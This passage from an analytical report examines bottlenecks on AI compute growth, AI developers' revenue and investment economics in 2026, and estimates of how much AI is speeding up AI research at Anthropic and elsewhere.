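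Epoch AI mentions solar panels with batteries and gas generators that are not connected to the grid. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites so that no single region has to supply it all. Epoch AI thinks electricity is unlikely to hold AI back before 2028 and that the problem looks solvable even after that. Patel agrees that power is a smaller obstacle than chips, since generating it is a much simpler business with far more skilled workers. (Legal limits on new data centres are a separate obstacle, which money may not remove.)

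Electricity could still become a serious limit later. If AI used 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 and its consumption kept growing 1.6-fold a year, by 2035 it would need about 13% of the world's 2030 supply. The world would then have to build power plants at a pace that a single industry could not quickly bring about, whatever premium it paid.

### Research staff

The number of machine learning papers published each year has doubled about every two years. 80,000 Hours assumes the research workforce must double every one to three years to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate. It expects hiring to keep up until about the end of the decade.

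Nobody has a good count of the people who advance AI, so the numbers in this example are invented. If there are 50,000 of them, and half a million people in the world could do the work, a workforce that doubles every two years would use up this pool in a little under seven years, around 2033. A pool twice as large would delay that by only two years, so the date doesn't depend much on how many suitable people exist.

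High salaries can quickly attract physicists and programmers from other jobs. After that, new researchers have to come through schools and universities, which takes many years. But AI might replace researchers directly, which it can't do with lithography machines. If it did, the supply of research labour would again depend on chips.

### Build-out times, and what money can change

Larger projects also take longer to build. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates how long a developer waits between deciding to expand and having a usable system.

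| Size of the investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

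Edelman's rule that each tenfold expansion takes a year longer than the last roughly summarizes these figures. If the first expansion takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes three, so yearly growth falls from tenfold to 3.2-fold and then to 2.2-fold. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, which fits the third expansion. The next two would take four and five years, so spending would take nine years to rise a hundredfold, instead of about six if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year.

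Edelman's rule is about spending, however, and a dollar buys more compute each year. If chips improve by 30% a year, a hundredfold rise in compute would take just under six years. That is about half as long as in the 80,000 Hours calculation, which assumes that the shortage of EUV machines has already begun. Edelman's rule fits the period before that shortage better than the period after it begins.

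The rule may also be too pessimistic about the next few years. Epoch AI concedes that the extra delay could be as short as four months per tenfold expansion. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects normally take one to two years. Part of the predicted delay comes from investors waiting for results before they commit more money, but Patel says Google's 2026 spending already includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

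The limits respond to money in very different ways:

| Limit | What money can do quickly | What still takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Outbid other users, buy generators and batteries | Large power plants |
| Memory | Outbid makers of phones and computers | New factories |
| Advanced processors | Outbid phone makers, use older factories | New factories |
| EUV machines | Very little | Growth across thousands of specialised suppliers |
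| Researchers | Hire from other fields | Education |

Time limits the supply of EUV machines more than money does, and the same is true to a lesser extent of new factories and researchers. A trillion dollars arriving in 2030 would mostly buy power and capacity away from other users, whereas the same money committed in 2026 could have expanded the supply chain. How tight these limits become therefore depends partly on how early investors are willing to commit money.

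### What slower compute growth would do to AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI capabilities. It measures those capabilities using METR's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks AI can complete.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms follow the Jones equation, but with compute for experiments in place of researchers, so they eventually improve at $r$ times the growth rate of that compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, the time horizon grows at the rate

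$$g_Y = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of compute and $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Both $\gamma$ and $r$ are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether $\gamma$ is constant. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single value of $\gamma$ explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the models used their compute. They estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

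They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and even week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

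AI has already progressed faster than some of these dates assume. Whitfill and colleagues extend a trend in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, but 80,000 Hours reports that it has doubled every four months since 2024 and exceeded 16 hours by September 2026. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2027, before the slowdown starts. A slowdown would then mainly delay year-long tasks.

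The faster trend also counts against strict proportionality, since compute growth did not speed up to match. 80,000 Hours attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning, whose share of training compute rose from a tiny fraction in 2024 to more than half. That share can't rise much further, so the extra speed may not last.

The model assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms, which rules out the software loop. It can therefore be used to estimate how slow the slow branch would be, but not how likely that branch is. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation and assume that staff numbers keep growing. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. This implies that staff growth contributes only about a tenth of current progress, so a hiring slowdown alone would matter much less than 80,000 Hours suggests.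 The estimate depends on rough figures for OpenAI, and growth in chips and staff would probably slow together anyway, because the same investment pays for both.

### The limit set by GDP

Even if ASML and the power companies could keep up, the size of the economy would eventually limit spending. AI Engineer's account of a conference talk by Becker reports forecasts that physical limits will remain manageable through 2030 while financial limits become more important, since neither large companies nor states can keep raising their spending indefinitely.

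Spending on training compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, a pace it could sustain for only a few years after 2030. If a cluster costs $200 billion in 2030 and that growth continues, one built in 2034 will cost about $8 trillion and one built in 2035 nearly $20 trillion, about a fifth of today's world output. Whether AI companies could raise even the first of these sums depends on their revenue.

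Once spending on AI stops rising as a share of GDP, it can grow only as fast as GDP. With 3% economic growth and chips that improve by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 34% a year, and a hundredfold increase would take nearly 16 years. If automation raised economic growth to 30%, the same increase would still take almost nine years, about twice as long as at the recent pace of threefold growth a year. Even economic growth that fast would not restore the compute growth of the 2020s unless AI also made chips improve much faster than 30% a year.

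## Whether AI revenue can pay for the next round of investment

Someone has to pay for each larger round of chip purchases long before AI spending reaches the limit set by world output. Individual firms already run the economic loop, in which AI revenue helps pay for more investment. The accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of a stock-market listing, show part of that loop.

### What customers pay

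News reports often quote annualised revenue, which multiplies recent monthly sales by twelve. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts Anthropic's July figure of more than $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, the annualised figure is far above its revenue over the past year.

Anthropic's numbers are the most reliable. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. US rules require auditors to check the annual figures in a prospectus, but not normally the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and its latest quarterly revenue figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The other figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue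 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* page and 80,000 Hours.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026, annualised | $80 billion | Sacra's estimate |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
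| OpenAI | End of November 2026, annualised | $50 billion | EconoTimes, no source named |
| Leading developers together | September 2026, annualised | $100 billion | 80,000 Hours' estimate |

The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

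Growth slowed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Three months at July's pace would have brought in about $16.3 billion, and actual third-quarter revenue was just 4% higher, so revenue seems to have grown little between July and September. If Sacra's estimate is right, growth resumed in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections.

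### What the companies spend

Anthropic earns far more from its existing models than it spends on serving and selling them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use.

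The next round will be much more expensive. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in agreements for computing capacity, mostly running into the 2030s. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a lower, earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The totals differ partly because some include optional spending.

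Anthropic's five largest agreements with stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. If partner fees and marketing keep taking 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need about $127 billion a year to cover this, nearly twice its third-quarter pace, before it pays any researchers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these commitments with customers who can leave at any time. From early 2027, however, Anthropic can give 90 days' notice on its agreement with SpaceXAI, which accounts for about $37 billion of the $103 billion.

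OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion, so revenue covered slightly less than half of them. At this rate OpenAI would lose about $44 billion a year, though its cash burn could be lower because operating costs usually include shares given to employees. Revenue did grow faster than costs between the two quarters, by about 50% compared with 24%.

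If OpenAI reaches its planned 12 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and a gigawatt costs about $10 billion a year to rent, compute alone would cost $120 billion a year, more than twice its current annualised revenue.

The large cloud companies spend even more. Patel estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $600 billion in 2026, about six times the revenue of the leading AI developers. They can draw on their other businesses, but 80,000 Hours puts the combined 2024 profits of Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at only about $250 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

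### When revenue can finance its own growth

Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute. Its spending can then keep growing at the same rate only if revenue grows as fast as spending. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage rise in revenue that follows a 1% rise in compute spending. If spending grows by a factor $G_t$ in one year, revenue grows by $G_t^{\varepsilon}$, and the next year's spending grows by the same factor:

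$$G_{t+1} = G_t^{\varepsilon}$$

If tripling compute spending only doubles revenue, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 0.63. The table starts with spending of 100.

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 2-fold | 300 |
| 2 | 2-fold | 1.55-fold | 600 |
| 3 | 1.55-fold | 1.32-fold | 929 |
| 4 | 1.32-fold | 1.19-fold | 1,224 |
| 5 | 1.19-fold | 1.12-fold | 1,457 |
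| 6 | 1.12-fold | 1.07-fold | 1,626 |

In this example, spending levels off at just under 20 times its starting point because each round earns a little less, relative to its cost, than the one before. This happens even though no customers leave and no investors panic.

Revenue can also grow for reasons other than compute spending, such as better algorithms, cheaper chips or customers learning to use what they have bought. If these add 30% to revenue every year, the growth of spending in the example settles at about twofold a year instead of fading. They would have to add 50% a year for spending to keep tripling annually.

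Cunningham and colleagues split this part of the loop into how much capability a company gains from 1% more training compute and how much output or revenue it gains from 1% more capability. The loop can accelerate on its own if the product of the two is above one. This can happen even with diminishing returns to compute, as long as customers pay disproportionately more for slightly better AI.

Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence about $\varepsilon$. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, compute spending grew 3.8-fold and revenue 14-fold, which would put $\varepsilon$ at about 2. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its revenue in early 2026 depended partly on compute it ordered before demand surged.

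Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending at about $5 billion, while Epoch AI's note puts it at nearly $10 billion. The larger figure seems more plausible, because Anthropic's total costs rose by about $7 billion from the second quarter to the third. If that figure is right, compute spending rose about 1.8-fold while revenue rose 1.47-fold, and $\varepsilon$ was about 0.65. One quarter is far too little to establish a trend, and some of the new capacity may earn its revenue later. But if several more quarters are similar, Anthropic will be close to the example in the table.

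### How much investors will add

Spending can keep growing on outside money even when revenue falls behind, and Edelman's rule of ten times current revenue is a rough guide to how much. In her Epoch AI conversation with Sevilla, she compares today's investors, who extrapolate recent growth by only a year or two, to those who funded British railways and the early internet.

At $100 billion of revenue, the rule allows about $1 trillion of investment a year. The $600 billion planned by the four cloud companies is below that, and some of it pays for things other than AI. So in 2026, the supply of chips probably limited investment more than investors' caution did.

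Investing ten times current revenue makes sense only while revenue grows quickly. If revenue triples every year, it will be nine times as high in two years, so the investment roughly equals the annual revenue investors expect by then. If they expect revenue to double each year, the same reasoning supports investing only four times current revenue.

This makes investment very sensitive to growth. Suppose a field earns $100 billion, investors expect revenue to triple every year, and they invest nine times current revenue, or $900 billion. If revenue then only doubles, to $200 billion, and investors start to expect doubling, they invest four times revenue, or $800 billion. Investment falls even though revenue doubled. This follows from Edelman's account of how investors think, though she does not draw the conclusion herself.

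Sevilla and Edelman's forecast of several hundred billion dollars of yearly revenue by 2030 now looks cautious. Revenue of $100 billion in 2026 would reach about $500 billion in 2030 if it grew 50% a year, and $1.6 trillion if it continued to double every year. AI companies could therefore meet the forecast even if growth slowed severely. But if investors extrapolated 50% growth for two years, they would invest only about 2.25 times current revenue.

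### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

80,000 Hours extends the revenue trend much further. It estimates that revenue at the leading developers grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. With threefold annual growth, revenue would pass $10 trillion a little over four years later, around the end of 2030. With 5.5-fold growth, this would take less than three years.

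Todd thinks systems earning $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI. He calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess, chosen because $1 trillion seems too low and $100 trillion would be close to world GDP. $10 trillion is just under a tenth of world GDP, while white-collar wages are about a quarter, or $25 trillion.

Whether AI could earn $10 trillion depends on its price as well as its abilities. The table shows what AI developers would earn from today's white-collar work if the amount of work stayed the same.

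| Price of AI work, relative to wages | AI does half the work | AI does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.3 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| 25% | $3.1 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| 10% | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

To earn $10 trillion this way, AI companies would have to automate all white-collar work while charging 40% of its present cost, or 80% of it while charging half. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of wages, complete automation would bring in only $2.5 trillion. Robots and entirely new kinds of work could add to these sums, and people would buy more of a service that became much cheaper. But AI could be close to AGI while its developers earned far less than $10 trillion, and the economic loop would then be weaker than Todd's trend suggests.

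The speed of the shift is also a problem. If revenue tripled from $2.7 trillion to $8.1 trillion in a single year, customers would have to redirect about 5% of world output to AI, unless output itself grew fast enough to cover the difference. Two more years of tripling would take revenue past $70 trillion, so revenue growth has to slow soon after 2030 even if AI does everything its developers hope.

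Revenue growth may already be slowing. Sacra's estimates for July and October imply that Anthropic's revenue was growing about 2.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's was not growing at all in October and November. A few months of unusually fast or slow sales can distort such figures, so they do not refute the longer trend, but they make it hard to assume that 5.5-fold growth will continue. If revenue only doubled every year from now on, it would reach $10 trillion around 2033.

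### Why revenue might stall

80,000 Hours describes how a stall could happen. Once AI does most of the work that a computer can quickly check, as in coding and mathematics, revenue from those easy tasks will stop growing, and further reinforcement learning may do little to improve AI at long, loosely defined projects. Coding tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth, so the company could hit this limit early. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says demand for Anthropic's products, including its coding tool Claude Code, may already be close to saturation.

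Free models that anyone can download would then catch up with the best commercial ones. Anthropic's high margin leaves plenty of room for rivals to charge less. If Anthropic had to halve its prices and sold twice as much as a result, its revenue would be unchanged, but the cost of serving customers would double, leaving 70 cents of each dollar instead of 85. If sales volume did not rise, revenue would halve and the money left after serving costs would fall by almost 60%.

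Prices are already falling. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI priced its new model GPT-6.1 Terra 50% below two of its other models, so a customer who switches from either has to use twice as much for OpenAI to earn the same. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its price cuts had increased usage. Its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months, so the extra usage may have done little more than offset the lower prices.

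Dependence on outside money is a further weakness. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion around its listing. That is over three times its revenue in the first nine months of the year. About $26 billion of this came from a private share sale. The buyers included Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Google and Microsoft, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so part of their investment may return to them as orders.

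Such circular deals cast more doubt on the funding than on the revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the businesses that buy it from them presumably want to use it. The suppliers' $26 billion is also only about a quarter of what Anthropic raised. Still, PitchBook (2026) warns that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, Anthropic could lose an investor and a source of revenue at the same time.

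### Why small improvements might open large markets

Customers may pay very little for AI until it works reliably, and then pay a great deal. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes a few dozen steps. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. A modest improvement in the model would turn a useless product into one people might pay for. Revenue could then grow faster than compute spending for a while, even if each extra unit of compute improved the model less than the last.

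AI also becomes easier to adopt as it gets closer to replacing a worker, because the customer has to reorganise less around its weaknesses. The number of organisations spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. They already include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Much of the future growth among the largest firms will therefore have to come from higher spending per customer, which would require AI to take on more of their work.

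A shortage of chips could also have caused the slowdown in autumn 2026. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. If so, its revenue will rise as new capacity arrives. The price cuts fit this explanation less well, since a company that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to charge them less. However, Anthropic attributes its own cuts partly to greater efficiency, and more efficient models also let it serve more customers with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

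### What a funding reversal would look like

The loop could fail because customers stop increasing their spending or because investors withdraw first. The data would look different in the two cases.

| Measure | Customers' spending stalls | Investors withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Levels off early | Keeps growing for a time |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | Falls as ordered capacity arrives | Rises as companies cut research |
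| Share of compute used for research | No clear change at first | Falls |
| New compute agreements | Fall after revenue disappoints | Fall before revenue does |

If investors withdrew, AI companies could cut research and look healthier for a while. Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026, and its operating loss was $693 million. It could have broken even by cutting that compute by an eighth. Customers would have noticed nothing at first, but the next generation of models would have arrived later. Rising profits together with shrinking research budgets would therefore be a sign of the slow branch.

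Some warning signs appeared in autumn 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers cut their valuation of Anthropic from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion over roughly the same period. OpenAI reduced its fundraising target to at most $20 billion, which would not cover two quarters of operating losses at its recent rate. Investors had become more selective, but they had not withdrawn. Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned price range, and they closed 17% higher on the first day.

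A reversal would probably hurt OpenAI sooner than Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion, and with the new money it has roughly $235 billion. That would cover the $103 billion yearly bill for more than two years, even with no revenue.

New compute agreements are a good early indicator of a slowdown. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion in mid-2026, and it has since signed about $245 billion of new minimums, including leases. If these commitments stopped growing, or if Anthropic gave notice that it was ending the SpaceXAI agreement without replacing the capacity, the change would be visible well before chip deliveries fell. Orders already placed would keep adding compute for another year or more, so a reversal in 2027 might not slow the growth of compute until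 2028 or 2029.

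## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

If growth in chips and research staff slows around 2030, the software loop might keep AI progress going, or speed it up, with an almost fixed stock of chips. How long a slowdown would last therefore depends heavily on how strong this loop is.

A few companies hold most of the evidence. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public figures, and METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks that autumn examining Anthropic's internal data.

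### Three links in the loop

Suppose a developer's algorithms become 1% more efficient. The next model is then slightly more capable, which adds to the developer's research effort, and the extra effort eventually produces further improvements in the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these three links, and the loop sustains itself if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

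Here $r$ is the returns to research, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Research effort combines human researchers, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for experiments. Treating all three as one quantity is a strong assumption, but it allows predictions of what AI researchers would achieve based on the record of human research.

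They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI constructs from many benchmarks. Their values are 1 for $r$ and 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, so the middle term has to be about 0.15:

$$1 \times 0.15 \times 6.5 \approx 1$$

To meet the condition, a model that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

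Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual response since early 2025 has been about 9%, which makes the product roughly 0.6. At that value, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to further gains totaling 1.5% before the effect dies out. On these figures, the loop amplifies progress but can't sustain an acceleration.

### How far to trust the 0.6

The returns to research are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which gives returns of 1. They measure the growth of effort by the growth of staff and experimental compute. They leave out the compute that runs AI researchers because nobody outside the companies knows how much the companies spend on it.

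Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that the loop is above the threshold under some and below it under others. The table keeps the other values fixed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 0.5 |
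| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The tenfold estimate is also the most recent, from February 2026. If it is right and research effort only tripled, the loop was already self-sustaining. But research effort may also have grown faster once companies began running large numbers of AI agents, which would lower the returns.

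The value of 6.5 comes from comparing models' index scores with their training compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would raise scores by the same amount, and they consider this link the best measured of the three.

The figure of 9% per point is the least reliable. It comes from spreading a fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding tool Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. But they were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the productivity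 gain and the 16 points belong to different models.

Self-reports like this are also unreliable. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing how badly people estimate such effects. METR (2026) separately surveyed technical workers, who typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Replacing the fourfold gain with a twofold one would lower the strength of the loop to about 0.3.

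Even a correct figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff work accounts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, which reduces the strength of the loop to 0.2.

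The same response can be calculated from spending. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one more index point is equivalent to 15–30% more AI labour. The response of research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For the response to reach 15%, that share would have to be half at the higher estimate and practically all at the lower one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have been more than 1% at the start, so it may still be small, but it could reach half quickly if it keeps growing at anything like this rate.

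Most of these corrections lower the estimate, but 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's help went from uncertain to large. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, so each of the latest index points probably adds more than each of the first few did.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its research AI does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of them. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

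These figures measure who does the work, but not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled under all the standard economic models he tried. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

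One reason for doubt is that people still have to check the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* accounts for this by counting only the part of AI's contribution that survives evaluation and reaches the next model. People could remain part of this process without weakening the self-improvement loop much if they reviewed work as fast as AI produces it.

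The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's November assessment, which estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR is confident that training compute did not grow any faster over this period, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before.

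New training methods could also make benchmark scores rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which think through a problem before answering. But those models arrived in 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes much of their effect, which makes them a poor explanation for a further doubling after October 2025.

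A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the result. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) notes that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The counterargument relies on models that Anthropic has not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed that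 AI speeds up Anthropic's research but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position on meeting that threshold changed. An amended prospectus stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

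In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold of 2. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval that extends well to either side of 2, so the data are too imprecise to establish the exact date.

### Why a doubled pace need not sustain itself

The doubling is consistent with a loop strength of only 0.6. A loop below the threshold still multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs, by 2 if its strength is 0.5 and by 2.5 if it is 0.6. Anthropic's chips and staff were still growing rapidly, so a loop too weak to sustain itself could have produced roughly what METR observed.

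If growth in chips and staff fell by half after 2030 and the strength of the software loop stayed at 0.5, progress would eventually fall by half too, to about its pace before October 2025. Progress in the slow branch would then be faster than a forecast without the loop suggests, but it would still slow down.

However, the full multiplier takes several rounds of model development to build up, so if the pace doubled within a year, the loop may be considerably stronger than 0.5. Its strength also seems to be changing. Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, this doubling would put the response above 15% a point if the new model scored less than about five points higher. But the company's gain was 1.9-fold,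 which suggests that much of the gain employees report does not speed up progress, or has not done so yet.

Measurements at one company may also understate the loop. *Recursive Criticality* models discoveries as spreading between developers through publications, hiring and shared tools. Suppose there are two developers, and a 1% gain at either one leads to 0.6% more progress at that developer and 0.5% more at its rival in the next round. Neither developer's loop would sustain itself alone, but a 1% gain at both would lead to a 1.1% gain at both in the next round, and the gains would keep growing by 10% per round. Redactions like Anthropic's presumably weaken this effect by making improvements harder for rivals to copy.

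### Spurts and narrow skills

A loop that exceeds one may not stay above it for long. AI helps most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, and it may run out of these. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on a small model, so it may not hold for newer agents or larger projects.

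OpenAI's tests suggest a similar limit. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems. A developer whose AI is excellent at optimisation but mediocre at debugging would make fast progress on some algorithms and little on others.

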